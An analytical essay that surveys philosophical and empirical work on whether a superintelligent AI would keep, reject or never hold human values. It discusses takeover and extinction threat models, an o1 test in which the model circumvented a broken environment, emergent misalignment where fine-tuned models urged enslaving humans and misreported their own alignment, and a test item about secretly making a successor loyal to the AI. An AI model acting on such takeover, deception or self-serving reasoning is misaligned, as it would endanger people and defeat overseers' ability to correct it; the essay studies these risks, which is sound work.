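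Plants, animals and people contain energy. Soares recalls, without having rechecked the figure, that burning everything alive on a square metre of land would yield about ten times as much energy as a day's sunlight on the same area. An AI that wanted energy could take both, so the Sun's far greater output would not protect us. If the AI wrapped the Sun in collectors, the Earth would freeze anyway. Soares adds that an AI might also kill us to prevent competition, since people who have just built one superintelligence might build another that could be a real rival to the first. Killing us might well be easier than watching us forever.

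Soares discusses the objection that people do not kill every animal they have no use for. Cars drastically reduced the number of horses, and most of the horses left in rich countries are there because people like them. An AI that liked having humans around would spare us for the same reason, but Soares thinks nobody knows how to build one.

Yudkowsky and Soares present the argument to general readers in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They claim that if anyone builds a superintelligence with methods at all like the present ones, everyone on Earth will die. They emphasise that developers grow AI systems rather than craft them, adjusting billions of numbers until a system performs well, without choosing or knowing what it ends up wanting. Their version therefore does not require a foolish programmer who tells a machine to make paperclips.

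Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with evolution, which favoured ancestors who ate energy-rich food but produced people who enjoy sucralose, a sweetener with almost no energy. An AI trained to be helpful might similarly come to want something that merely accompanied helpfulness during training. Once it was powerful enough, it could get that thing without helping anyone. They therefore want governments to agree to stop the development of superintelligence everywhere. The comparison illustrates how training can go wrong but gives little indication of how often it will. Developers, unlike evolution, can plan ahead, test a system against their aims and train it again, as long as it does not hide what it wants.

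### The price of a little sunlight

Some people who favour building AI as fast as possible reply that the solar system is enormous, so a superintelligence could leave the Earth alone and hardly notice. *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (Yudkowsky, 2024) answers by calculating how much the AI would give up by sparing us. It supposes that the AI has built a shell of collectors around the Sun and would have to leave a hole in it for sunlight to reach the Earth.

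The Sun shines equally in all directions. By the time its light reaches us, it has spread over an imaginary sphere with the Sun at the centre and a radius of 1.5 × 10¹¹ metres, the distance from the Sun to the Earth. The area of a sphere is 4πd², where d is the radius. The Earth, whose own radius R is 6.4 × 10⁶ metres, blocks a flat disc of that light with an area of πR². Its share is therefore

πR² ÷ 4πd² = (6.4 × 10⁶)² ÷ (4 × (1.5 × 10¹¹)²) = (4.1 × 10¹³) ÷ (9.0 × 10²²) ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

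or about 4.5 parts in ten billion. Yudkowsky compares this with the fortune of Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods magnate, which he puts at 170 billion dollars. The same share of it is about 77 dollars. Arnault could easily afford to send you 77 dollars, but you should not expect the money to arrive.

The small amount of sunlight Earth needs does not settle whether an AI would spare it. Suppose an AI values the Sun's whole output at 1 and human survival at w, on the same scale. It gains by leaving the hole that lets sunlight reach Earth only if w is greater than 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰. An AI with a w of one in a billion would leave the hole, but an AI with a w of zero would close it, even if Earth were a thousand times narrower and received a millionth as much sunlight. Zhao's condition of nearly infinite energy has the same weakness, because an agent that always gains a little from more energy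 has no reason to stop while any is left.

People sometimes reply that Arnault does give money away. He would probably also pay 77 dollars to save a town he had never visited, but he would do it because he cares, at least slightly, whether strangers live or die. Yudkowsky argues that his wealth alone would not make him pay. Trade doesn't solve the problem either, because the sunlight could be worth more to the AI than anything we made with it, which is consistent with comparative advantage.

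An AI that did care could look after us with much less energy than it would lose through the hole. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion of us need about 800 billion watts, roughly five millionths of the sunlight that falls on the Earth. Feeding us in the usual way would take much more, because crops waste most of the light they receive. Yudkowsky uses the figure to argue that the size of the solar system hardly matters, because a superintelligence would not need a large one to keep us alive if we could make it care about us, and a large one would not help if we couldn't.

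His argument also assumes that at least one superintelligence would want all the sunlight it could get. Yudkowsky gives an example of an AI's persistence from security tests of OpenAI's 2024 model o1. The testers asked it to break into a program, but a fault had kept the program from starting. The model searched the surrounding system, found a way to start the program itself, and made it output the secret it was supposed to steal. Yudkowsky thinks companies that train AI on ever harder problems will get systems that persist like this, since an easygoing AI would solve fewer of them and make less money. He adds that even a lazy superintelligence might build a tireless one to do its work.

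Persisting at a task is quite different from wanting all the energy in the solar system. The model stopped when it had what the testers asked for, as an AI with a limited task would. Yudkowsky argues more convincingly that if there were many superintelligences and most were satisfied with few resources, a single one that wanted more could use up the rest unless the others stopped it.

### Whether a tiny amount of care would be enough

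Paul Christiano, an American alignment researcher, thinks an AI takeover would be a disaster but doubts that it would kill everyone. In a reply to Soares's post, he guesses that an AI would gain only between a trillionth and a billionth more resources by killing us. Most of that gain would come from expanding sooner, since keeping the Earth fit for people might delay the AI by about a month. He thinks the energy in living things is trivial by comparison. Soares's own figure supports him, since ten days of sunlight is very little to an AI that could have the Sun for billions of years.

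When so small a share of its resources is at stake, he argues, the outcome depends on whether the AI has even a slight preference about us, and in which direction. Humanity spends more than a trillionth of its income (about 100 dollars a year) on many things, including protecting wildlife, treating fictional characters well, and respecting gods that most of the people paying are sure do not exist. An AI that had grown out of a civilisation and dealt with it for years might easily have some similar preference. Christiano thinks nobody understands AI psychology well enough to be confident that it would have none.

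Soares replies that his post is about an AI that does not care at all, and that he was not trying to show that an AI would be like that. But he also thinks that getting an AI to care even a tiny bit, in a way that survives as it becomes more capable and reflects on itself, is almost as hard as the whole alignment problem. He finds it moderately likely that an AI would care slightly about something rather like humans, though he does not think this would save us, because the AI might satisfy its concern with an improved copy of us.

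The fragility of value matters even if an AI is fond of people. Some people who want to preserve nature would also like to end the suffering of wild animals. With unlimited power, they might keep the forests but redesign the deer so that they didn't suffer. An AI with a similar fondness for people might replace us with creatures that smiled more and never quarrelled, and might not count our disappearance as a loss. It could easily spare the sunlight we need, but it would use that sunlight to support our replacements.

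One participant in the discussion suggests a kind of care that is less exposed to this danger. An AI might learn from human culture to respect the boundaries of other beings, whether or not it likes humans in particular. It would not want to create people if there were none, but it would avoid violating the boundaries of existing people, and of intelligent octopuses too. Someone who leaves his neighbours alone out of respect has no reason to replace them with nicer ones. Whether training would produce such respect is as uncertain as whether it would produce affection.

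Christiano still puts the chance that a takeover would kill billions of people at about half, mostly for reasons other than indifference. AIs at war with each other might strip the Earth because a few days' delay could mean defeat. A weak AI might need to kill many people to win. An AI might have preferences that are bad for us, such as wanting this particular planet as a data centre or disliking humans. Soares thinks a single AI could quickly become too strong to fight, so he considers long wars between AIs less likely.

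Their disagreement partly reflects what each of them cares about. Soares says he cares mainly about what becomes of the universe, and much less about whether a few humans survive on a converted asteroid. Another participant objected that most people care much more about whether they and their families will be killed, so anyone who tells them this will almost certainly happen had better be right. The same person added that climate campaigners should not claim that missing the next emissions target will kill everybody.

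### An estimate of the deaths

In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, estimates how many people would die if AIs acting flagrantly against their developers' intentions had seized effectively all power. He estimates that, on average, about half of the people now alive would die, and he puts the chance of extinction at about 25 per cent. He counts it as death if an AI changes someone's mind beyond recognition without consent.

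Greenblatt thinks the AIs' industrial expansion would kill everyone, perhaps by boiling the oceans, if they had no reason to prevent it. But he expects that keeping people alive would delay the expansion by less than a month and use well under a billionth of the resources the AIs could eventually reach, so a very small motive might be enough. He puts the chance that they would have at least a small motive at about 85 per cent. They might have acquired it in training, or they might expect others, such as aliens they meet later, to reward them for sparing humanity.

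AIs that cared slightly about humans might still fail to spare them. They might be too impatient to accept even a month's delay, or competing too fiercely for any of them to be kind. They might also never get round to it, as people and organisations seldom get round to very low priorities, even easy ones. Greenblatt gives these failures about a 20 per cent chance, and lowers it to 15 because the AIs might care about us much more than slightly. Overall, he estimates a 25 per cent chance that expansion kills a large share of humanity, including a 15 per cent chance that it kills everyone.

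He adds a 4 per cent chance of extinction by AIs that actively want to kill people or do something equivalent to them. The fight for power itself adds about 5 per cent, since killing people might make it easier to win or keep control. The total is roughly 25 per cent. In the other 75 per cent of cases he expects about 35 per cent of people to die, which adds about another quarter of humanity and brings the average death toll to about half.

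The steps look somewhat more precise than they are, and Greenblatt himself calls the notes speculative and low-effort. The estimate depends heavily on the 85 per cent figure. One reader who accepted the reasoning put the chance that AIs would care even a little at no more than 10 or 15 per cent. The reader argued that if we were good enough at alignment to make an AI care about actual people, it would probably not have taken over, and that a failed attempt would be much more likely to leave it fond of crude simulated humans who praised its work all day.

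The same reader describes what a successful small motive might look like. Suppose an AI loses 1 point for each living person it kills, gains 10 points for each star it gives to humans, and gains 1,000 points for each star it uses itself. Killing eight billion people would lose it as many points as it would gain from using eight million stars, so it would go to great lengths to avoid killing us. But it would never give us a star. We would be safe and would own almost nothing, for as long as the AI kept those preferences.

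Greenblatt thinks it should make little practical difference whether a takeover would kill 25 or 90 per cent of people, because people would lose control of the future either way. This is reasonable advice for someone deciding whether to prevent a takeover. But the difference might matter a great deal to someone choosing between a slightly more dangerous AI that would spare people and a slightly safer one that would not.

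### Whether most goals lead to power

Yudkowsky, Soares, Christiano and Greenblatt expect that powerful AIs would probably want to expand, though they disagree about how this would harm humans. Some philosophers have recently questioned how far instrumental convergence supports that expectation.

In *Instrumental Divergence*, J. Dmitri Gallow uses decision theory to ask what a superintelligence would probably do if its basic desires were selected at random from all possible ones. He finds that it would tend to favour options that leave less to chance. A gamble is worth an average of its possible results, and averages tend to fall somewhere in the middle, so the best of several options is more likely to be a sure thing. He also agrees with Omohundro that it would tend to keep its desires as they are.

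Gallow also finds a tendency to keep more choices open. Suppose an AI can choose between a door that leads to one outcome and a door that leads to a choice among three. If its ranking of the four outcomes is random, its favourite is behind the second door three times out of four. This partly supports the fear that an AI would resist being switched off, since being switched off usually closes off choices. But Gallow does not find a general tendency to seek resources, self-improvement or survival, and he concludes that the tendencies he does find are at best weak evidence for Bostrom's fear of a catastrophe.

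The result depends on desires being random. For every possible AI that wants to make something, there is another that wants nothing to exist, and that AI has no use for resources or its own survival. But people will build AIs to do jobs, and jobs such as running a factory or curing a disease usually go better with more resources. So the desires AIs actually get may lead them to seek power more often than random ones would. Those desires are also more likely than random ones to include some concern for people, since hardly any customer wants a factory run by an AI that is willing to kill people nearby.

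Christian Tarsney, in *Will Artificial Agents Pursue Power by Default?*, finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals, but thinks the claim may not help us predict much. Often we cannot say which of two options gives an agent more power until we know what it wants. An AI that could take over either a shipping company or a television network would gain a different kind of power from each, and someone who knew only that it sought power could not predict which it would choose.

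Tarsney makes an exception for an AI with a good chance of complete or nearly complete power over the world. Such an AI would have reason to seize that power for almost any goal, since complete power would include power over both ships and television. His criticism therefore does little to weaken the fear of a single dominant superintelligence. It casts more doubt on predictions about weaker systems, including those that would have to start gathering power long before they had a realistic hope of complete control.

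## Would a superintelligence reject human values or never have held them?

An AI with complete power could ruin people because it had considered human values and rejected them, or because it had never cared about them. The harm might look the same to its victims, but the two causes call for different precautions.

| | Rejection on reflection | Indifference |
|---|---|---|
| What goes wrong | The AI examines the values people gave it and drops them | The AI pursues another goal, and people are in the way |
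| Does it understand human values? | Yes, since it judges them | Perhaps very well, but this doesn't move it |
| Did it ever hold them? | Yes, at least as rules its makers installed | No, or only a rough imitation of them |
| What would prevent it | Never building an AI that chooses its own values, or restraints that work without its consent | Getting the values right before the AI becomes powerful |

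If the rejection account is right, even perfectly installed values would fail, and better training would only help the AI understand the values it was rejecting. If the indifference account is right, perfectly installed values would last, because the AI would protect them like any other goal, but values that were nearly right could fail. A laboratory that feared rejection should therefore stop trying to teach machines ethics, while one that feared indifference should work much harder at it and release nothing powerful until it had succeeded.

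Much of the disagreement depends on what it means to hold a value. A tourist who covers her head in a temple follows a local rule and takes the scarf off when she leaves, while a believer may keep hers on all day. Zhao's super-AI treats human ethics as the tourist treats the temple's rule, so it is easy to see why it would stop following them.

### One AI and three ways of counting people

Suppose an AI runs a mining company, its only goal is to extract ore, and the richest deposit lies under a town. Measured against that goal, digging through the town would score 10 and mining around it would score 7. The AI's makers could include the townspeople in this calculation in three ways.

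| How the people count | Mines around the town | Digs through the town | What the AI does |
|---|---|---|---|
| An outside rule forbids digging there | 7 | 10 | Removes the rule and digs |
| Their welfare is worth 5 to the AI | 7 + 5 = 12 | 10 | Spares the town |
| Their welfare is worth 5, but faked welfare earns the 5 too | 7 + 5 = 12 | 10 + 5 = 15 | Fakes the welfare and digs |

Zhao's deletion argument describes the outside rule. The AI loses three points under this rule and gains nothing from it, so it will remove the rule if it can.

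Goal preservation applies to the AI that values the townspeople's welfare. It could erase its concern for them and then dig, which would score a full 10 by its new goal. But it has to decide by its current goal, which values a future without the town at 10 and a future with it at 12. So it keeps its concern, and Zhao's conclusion that installing ethics is pointless doesn't apply to it.

Fragility of value describes an AI that can fake welfare. For example, its makers might measure welfare by a yearly survey of how contented the residents are, and the AI might be able to fill in the forms itself effortlessly. It would still want good survey results as much as it did on its first day, so it would not have rejected anything.

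Prinzing argues in *Friendly superintelligent AI* that most of the final goals we could give an AI would leave such loopholes. Bostrom's term for this is "perverse instantiation", where the AI meets a goal as worded but not as its makers meant it. In one of Bostrom's cases, an AI whose goal is to make people smile paralyses their facial muscles into a smile.

The AI would lose 3 points by sparing the town, so the welfare term has to be worth more than 3 to save the town. If the AI became a hundred times better at mining, it might have to choose between 1,000 points and 700, and a welfare term still worth 5 would be too small to make up the difference.

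However, sparing people might take very few resources, as Paul Christiano argues. If sparing its people lowered the AI's score by only a millionth of a point, almost any real concern for them would save the town. But if faking the surveys earned the full 5 points, the AI would still dig, because it would gain that millionth of a point. If faking them earned only 4.9 points, the AI would lose a tenth of a point by faking and gain only a millionth by digging, so it would leave the town alone. Nearly right values are therefore fatal when sparing people means giving up a lot or when the AI cannot tell real welfare from a fake, and otherwise they may be good enough.

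Zhao could object that the example gives the AI a fixed way of scoring, whereas a being with free will would decide for itself what to count.

### An AI that reconsiders its goals

Some Western philosophers also think a superintelligence would reconsider its goals, but expect this to make it safer. In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, Müller and Cannon (2021) reduce the usual argument for extinction risk to two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and the second is the orthogonality thesis. They accept both premises, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each, so the conclusion doesn't follow.

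They argue that the premise about control concerns general intelligence, meaning human intelligence and more of it, while the orthogonality thesis concerns instrumental intelligence, the skill of reaching a set goal. They compare a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to carry out his orders, with a general, who has to keep asking what the problem is and may decide to lose a battle to win the war. Similarly, an adult playing chess with a small child may let the child win because he remembers why they are playing.

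Omohundro's chess robot becomes dangerous only when it reasons about things beyond the game, such as its electricity supply and the people who might switch it off. Müller and Cannon ask why a machine that can reason this broadly would not also ask whether winning at chess is worthwhile. They imagine a superintelligent Go program that can work out that it should rob a bank to bribe its opponent, or kill everyone to be sure of winning, but supposedly can never work out that keeping a promise is better than breaking it. They call this limit on its reasoning arbitrary.

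Zhao also thinks a mind with real intelligence can examine its own rules, but he expects this to lead the AI to discard ethics, while Müller and Cannon think it might lead the AI to ethics.

Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that being able to consider a thought is different from being able to accept it. A superintelligence could consider any idea we can, including that the moon is made of green cheese, but it would be too intelligent to believe that. Whether it would believe that killing all humans is bad depends on what "bad" means. If it means "likely to lead to fewer wins at Go", the claim is false, and the superintelligence would be too intelligent to accept it. If it means "contrary to the Ten Commandments", the superintelligence could easily see that the claim is true but would have no reason to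 care.

This answers the charge that the argument uses "intelligence" in two senses. The argument requires only that an AI have enough general ability to outmanoeuvre people, not that it be unable to think about ethics. Müller and Cannon accept that highly capable instrumental AI could do enormous damage if people designed or used it badly. According to Dung's *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?*, an opponent of the orthogonality thesis has to defend the claim that moral reasoning and knowledge limit the final goals a system can have, not just that the system can reason about ethics.

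### By what standard would it choose?

Yudkowsky pointed out that an AI could judge its goals wrong only by some standard. The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors once asked Häggström why a superintelligence that wanted paperclips couldn't see that preserving ecosystems was a better goal, and switch to it. Häggström answered that if it did, its goal had always been to make paperclips only until it found something worthier, by a standard it already had.

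Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, calls the general problem "Hume's dilemma", after the philosopher David Hume. If an AI changes its final goal for a reason, that reason seems to come from a deeper goal, which was its real final goal all along. If it changes its final goal for no reason, the change is arbitrary.

If a superintelligence judges by a deeper goal, rejecting human values on reflection is much closer to indifference than it seems. Zhao's super-AI deletes its ethics because it wants to be free. It never judged by human ethics, so in that sense it never held human values. It differs from an indifferent AI mainly in having thought about them. The remedy would then be the Western one, to make concern for people part of the deeper goal.

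But the deeper standard could itself be one of our values. People often leave a religion because of the honesty it taught them. Human values conflict, and they include a willingness to revise some of them in light of others, so an AI that held them perfectly would have the same conflicts and the same willingness. It might, for example, decide that our preference for our own species was unfair. This is the most plausible way that perfectly installed values could lead to rejection. Goal preservation is also a weaker guarantee here than for an AI that wants paperclips, because people seldom guard all their present values against change.

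An AI might also give up a goal because doing so serves that goal. In another of Häggström's stories, a stronger AI that wants to preserve ecosystems captures the paperclip machine. It threatens to destroy the machine and every paperclip it can find, but offers to maintain a mountain-sized heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips if the machine rewrites its goal. The machine works out that accepting the offer will lead to more paperclips, so it rewrites its goal. An AI that cared about people might likewise agree to stop caring if a rival threatened to kill them otherwise and could be trusted to protect them afterwards. A superintelligence without rivals would not face this choice.

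An AI that chose by no standard could no more judge humanity than a tossed coin could. It might still be dangerous, because a goal picked at random need not include people. Zhao blames AI on the self-defined human, and he expects everyone to choose the greatest powers. Self-defined humans must therefore have preferred power from the start, even if they may seem to choose without a standard.

Young E. Rhee, a philosopher at Dongguk University, gave a different reason for doubting that goals can vary freely. According to Fudan University, Rhee told the 2025 Shanghai forum that goals come from a being's lived experience, and that its body and surroundings shape its intelligence. Rhee argued that this undermines the fear that a superintelligence would eliminate people for the sake of efficiency. If Rhee is right, a superintelligence would have its own standard, and nobody could make it pursue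 paperclips or care about people just by writing that goal down. But a machine's experience might be very unlike ours, so its goals might be too.

### Whether coherence could be the standard

Petersen tries to resolve the dilemma with coherence, the fit among a mind's goals and beliefs. He thinks coherence can guide the choice of a goal without being a goal itself. He first points out that even "make as many paperclips as possible" is too vague to program. The AI would need to know whether staples or clips 20 nanometres long count, and whether something is still a paperclip when nobody is left to clip paper. No programmer could settle all of this in advance, so the AI would have to learn what its goal was.

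People often change what they value. Scrooge, the miser in Dickens's *A Christmas Carol*, comes to prefer good company to money, and most readers think he has changed for the better. Even if he always wanted happiness and has only found a better way to get it, happiness is so vague that deciding what it consists of is hardly different from choosing a goal.

Petersen thinks coherence also has to hold over time, so a coherent agent would have to cooperate with its later selves. He borrows an example of an agent who doesn't from the philosopher Sharon Street. Hortense, like Parfit's man, does not care about pain on future Tuesdays, so she books a painful operation for a Tuesday to save a little on the anaesthetic. She knows that when Tuesday comes she will be horrified and cancel, so she has to hire thugs to drag her there.

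Because software can copy itself, a superintelligence would have no sharp line between its later self and a descendant that carries on its goals. Petersen argues that the line between its earlier self and its designers is no sharper. The paperclip AI continues a project its designers began, so it would consider their goals when working out its own, and would see that they wanted paperclips people could use. Since the designers' goals are connected to other people's, the AI would end up looking for a goal that fitted everyone's, which Petersen thinks is very close to ethical reasoning.

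The step to the designers is weak. A man may discover that his parents had him so that somebody would inherit the farm, which explains why he was born but doesn't oblige him to become a farmer. An AI could likewise understand exactly what its makers intended and still want something else.

Coherence also does not tell an AI which of two conflicting commitments to give up. Zhao's super-AI wants to be free but carries a code that limits its freedom. It could resolve the conflict by deleting the code or by wanting less freedom, and both results would be equally coherent. Petersen mentions a similar objection by the philosopher Allan Gibbard, that a perfectly coherent Caligula could aim to maximize suffering.

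Petersen calls his argument the best story he can construct for this conclusion, and admits that it would not apply to an AI that could be given a simple goal ready-made. He puts the chance that a superintelligence would automatically be ethical at about 30 per cent, which is too low to rely on.

### Moral truth

An AI could escape the dilemma if some goals were simply right and it could discover which. The idea comes from Immanuel Kant, who held that a fully rational being would also be fully moral. Hume thought that reason serves desires and cannot supply them. On his view, learning a fact can change what someone wants only in a limited way. A man about to drink a glass of gin will put it down if he learns that it contains petrol, but he does so because he already wanted gin and did not want to be poisoned.

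Häggström lists three conditions that must all hold for a superintelligence to become good by discovering the truth about morality. There must be a true morality that doesn't depend on what anyone wants, any sufficiently intelligent agent must be able to discover it, and anyone who discovers it must be moved to act on it. He calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order". If each condition had a 50% chance of being true, independently of the others, the chance of all three being true would be one in eight.

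The requirement that knowledge must move the knower is probably the hardest to meet, because people often know what they ought to do and don't do it. Müller and Cannon reply that several traditions in ethics deny that someone who fails to act really knows. That may be true if "really knowing" includes caring, but then a superintelligence could know everything else about morality and still lack that kind of knowledge. Sven Bernecker, a philosopher who also spoke in Shanghai, argued from Kant that a superintelligence could learn to govern its own thinking, partly by taking up other people's points of view. But it could do that without caring about those people, as a confidence trickster does with his victim.

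Häggström is sceptical about the Tall Order but admits that his defence of the standard argument partly assumes it is false. If the Tall Order were true, an AI could not keep paperclips as a stable final goal, and his answer to Lindenfors would fail. He concludes that this possibility lowers the risk but does not remove it.

Even a superintelligence that found the moral truth and obeyed it might not spare us. Häggström recalls a case from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* in which the true morality requires as much pleasure as possible. The AI would then have reason to turn all the matter it could reach into whatever produced the most pleasure per kilogram, which would not be human brains. Bostrom suggested a compromise in which people kept the Milky Way and gave up the other hundred billion or so galaxies. Müller and Cannon don't advocate human extinction, but they think there are some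 arguments that it would be the best outcome, and that these might persuade a superintelligence.

*What might superintelligences value?* (Oxford University Press, 2015) argues against trying to build a friendly AI. It argues that a machine could reliably look after people only if it understood from the inside what it is like to have goals, pains and relationships, so it would have to be a rational agent. If Kant was right, the values of rational agents converge. While trying to understand the universe, the machine might discover a God or a cosmic purpose to which humans were irrelevant, and reluctantly put us aside. People who tried to make it friendly might then end up worse off than if they had left it alone.

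This resembles Zhao's warning that an AI becomes more dangerous as its inner life becomes more like ours, though here the danger comes from reason rather than human wickedness. The claim that a good carer must understand us from the inside is doubtful. An aquarium keeper can keep fish healthy for years without knowing what it is like to be a fish. A machine that learned that people are unimportant to the universe would not necessarily stop caring about them, since many parents believe this about their own children and love them no less.

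Stuart Armstrong suggested to Häggström a possibility between Hume's view and Kant's. An AI's goals might shift as it reflects and eventually settle, as rain falling on hills runs down into one lake or another. The orthogonality thesis implies about as many lakes as places for rain to fall, and the Tall Order implies only one. If there were just a few, developers would not need to install exactly the right values, since they could start the AI on a slope that led to a good lake. But if no lake matched current human values, the AI would drift away from them even if developers had installed them perfectly.

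### Whether evolution discredits human values

The charge that human values are parochial is strongest when it concerns how we came to have them. Dale and Saad explain evolutionary debunking with a case inspired by the philosopher Richard Joyce. You believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, then learn that someone gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. The belief could still be true, and one species of baobab does grow wild there. But you no longer have any reason to trust the belief, because the pill would have produced it whether or not it was true.

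A superintelligence could object that evolution gave us whatever values helped our ancestors have descendants, so if those values matched a moral truth, that would be luck. This objection is much stronger than the complaint that our values belong to only one species, because it explains why we would feel sure of them even if they were wrong.

The damage depends on the argument's scope. In a mild version, our moral ideas are roughly right but use categories that suit our own kind. An AI that followed these ideas would miss the exact truth, but the results might still be tolerable. Other versions discredit only some values. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer argue that evolution gives us reason to distrust self-interest as a guide to what matters, but not impartial concern for everyone's good. François Jaquet makes a similar argument against our preference for our own species.

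These selective versions may be the most dangerous for people, because an AI that accepted them would still have a standard for rejecting human priority. In the mining example, the 5 points for the townspeople's welfare would become 5 points for the same amount of welfare in anyone. If the AI could create other happy beings where there was no ore, it could dig through the town and still score 15. The new beings would really be happy, so nobody could call this a counterfeit. The townspeople could reply that a debt to people who already exist is not a debt to produce happiness somewhere, but the AI might suspect that this idea also came from evolution.

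Joyce and Street apply the argument to all our moral values at once. In that form it defeats itself as a reason to discard them because, as Dale and Saad point out, any judgement about which standard should replace them would be suspect too. The AI might conclude that nothing is right or wrong, but this would give it no more reason to harm people than to help them.

A superintelligence's own values would be open to the same doubt. Dale and Saad note that an AI would know that humans helped choose its values, and that humans are products of evolution and often careless about truth when they influence others. Any wish for freedom that came from its training would therefore be at least as doubtful as our ethics.

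A superintelligence could also keep a value without claiming that the value was true. Someone who learned that a pill had made him love the sea would not have discovered a mistake, because loving the sea is not a belief about it, and he might happily go on sailing. Similarly, Dale and Saad observe that nobody tries to debunk the rules of etiquette, because we already think people's attitudes determine them. An AI that simply wanted people to flourish would have no claim to retract, unless it also wanted to value only what was objectively right.

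This doesn't protect every view that bases morality on attitudes. On some of these views, the right values are those we would keep after careful reflection on all the facts. Suppose someone who accepts such a view thinks that wasting food is always wrong. If knowing how that conviction evolved would lead her to give it up on reflection, then by her own theory it was never a moral truth.

Dale and Saad expect that a developer who tried to keep such arguments from an AI would fail, since a capable AI with internet access would find them or work them out. It might also infer from their absence that someone had something to hide. Teaching it to accept a few good debunking arguments has risks as well. An AI that learned to distrust loyalty to one's species because that loyalty grew out of tribal feeling might also come to distrust loyalty to friends and family. It might also hide its doubts until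 after its release, as a child in a strict religious home may hide hers until she moves away.

Dale and Saad recommend that an AI should err on the side of changing its values too little, because people can later correct an AI that is too stubborn but may not get the chance to correct one that is too easily persuaded. They propose a parliament of AIs with different moral outlooks, which could act only when nearly all its members agreed. To test it, developers might invent evidence that our belief that early death is bad is an evolutionary accident, then let the members vote on whether to kill someone in return for a slightly larger budget. If the rules required unanimity, one unpersuaded member could prevent the killing.

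The proposal addresses Zhao's fear better than most Western proposals, because it does not depend on any single AI keeping the values people gave it. But the AIs involved would have to differ in more than their instructions. If they were all copies of one model, a single clever argument might persuade them all to abandon those values.

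## What today's AI systems show about learned human values

As far as anyone can tell, no AI in use today examines its own values and chooses among them as Zhao's super-AI would, so no experiment can yet show whether such an AI would keep human values. But researchers can use existing language models to test some of the philosophers' premises about how machines acquire values. The most important of these is Zhao's belief that AI starts out free of human selfishness, which is doubtful for models that learn from human writing.

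### Bad advice and its side effects

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues gave a language model a short round of extra training, called fine-tuning, on computer code with security flaws. The model learned to write insecure code, and it also began to recommend enslaving humans and to give malicious advice on subjects unrelated to programming. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues report in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) that others have since produced it by fine-tuning models on subtly harmful medical, legal or financial advice, and even on purely aesthetic preferences.

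When Betley's group presented the same kind of flawed code as material for a course, the effect largely disappeared, so the code alone does not seem to cause it. The model apparently inferred what sort of author would put a flaw in a stranger's program without mentioning it. A novelist who decides that a character cheats his customers will probably have him lie to his wife as well. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) builds on this control and locates the bad character inside a model before any harmful training.

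Vetter and colleagues trained copies of four downloadable models from Meta, Alibaba and Google on 5,400 examples of subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice, and other copies on sound advice in the same fields. They asked every copy eight open-ended questions, 30 times each, and had another model grade the answers. It marked 17 to 35 per cent of the answers from the copies trained on harmful advice as misaligned, compared with less than 0.5 per cent from the others.

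They also looked inside the models for "features", patterns of internal activity that go with a particular subject or tone. Bad training had strengthened features for manipulation, sarcasm and attempts to talk a model out of its rules, and weakened features for empathy and refusal. Strengthening a single feature in a Google model that had no harmful training produced misaligned answers 62 per cent of the time. In another Google model, one feature produced declarations such as "One world, one people, all worshipping me", and weakening it in the badly trained copies cut misaligned answers to about 1 per cent.

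To find out where the features came from, Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents from an open collection, which stood in for the models' undisclosed training text. The documents that activated the features most strongly were often about villains and domination, so the hostile character seems to come from human writing. Further training on those documents did not reliably make a model hostile, but training on question-and-answer pairs that an AI had written from the same material did. Apparently, a model can be trained on a lot of text about tyrants without behaving like one, but become hostile when trained on examples of answering people as a tyrant would.

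All this counts against Zhao's claim that an AI would be good by nature because it lacks selfish genes. Language models have no genes, but they have learned in detail how selfish people talk and act. The experiments give weaker support to the idea that learning from humans makes an AI vicious, since these models were seldom hostile until someone trained them to give bad advice. They had also learned from human writing how kind and honest people behave. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that a little further training on harmless data, even on unrelated subjects, can undo the effect of training on bad advice. I think the experiments mainly show that people can make a model's learned character better or worse.

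That is less reassuring than it sounds, because a few thousand examples can take a language model from understanding evil to sharing it.

The reversal may also be less complete than it looks. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) cites work by Dubiński and colleagues in which common remedies, such as mixing in harmless data, hid the problem from general tests, but it still appeared when a question resembled the harmful training data. Asking the model is not a reliable check either. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) reports that when researchers fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 32B on six harmful datasets, some of the resulting models gave harmful answers at high rates while describing themselves as well aligned and rejecting their own harmful answers.

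*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) raises the possibility that harmful training, besides bringing out a villainous character the model had already learned, damages its ability to keep its characters distinct. The resulting behavior would then be partly confused.

Trainers changed these models from outside, with very little intervention. None of the models considered human ethics and decided against it. These cases are much closer to the incitement that Zhao warned against at the Tsinghua forum than to the deletion argument.

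### What a model reads about AI

Much writing about AI describes machines that turn on their makers, and some of it comes from philosophers who want to prevent this. If a model learns from such writing how an AI is supposed to behave, the warnings could help cause the behavior they describe. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* by training four versions of a small language model from scratch on about 550 billion tokens, varying only the text about AI.

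They tested the versions on 4,174 questions, each describing a situation and offering a good and a bad choice. The bad choice would help an AI pursue almost any aim, for instance by letting it avoid shutdown. In one question, the AI designs its successor and can either give it the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the AI's own goals. Two of the versions were also trained on stories about AIs, written by other AI systems, which made up about 1 per cent of their training text. The stories dealt with situations like those in 2,671 of the questions, and the remaining 1,503 tested whether what the versions learned from the stories carried over to other situations.

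| What the model read about AI | Bad choices, situations the stories covered | Bad choices, other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Web text with most writing about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus stories of AIs behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus stories of AIs behaving well | 9% | 6% |

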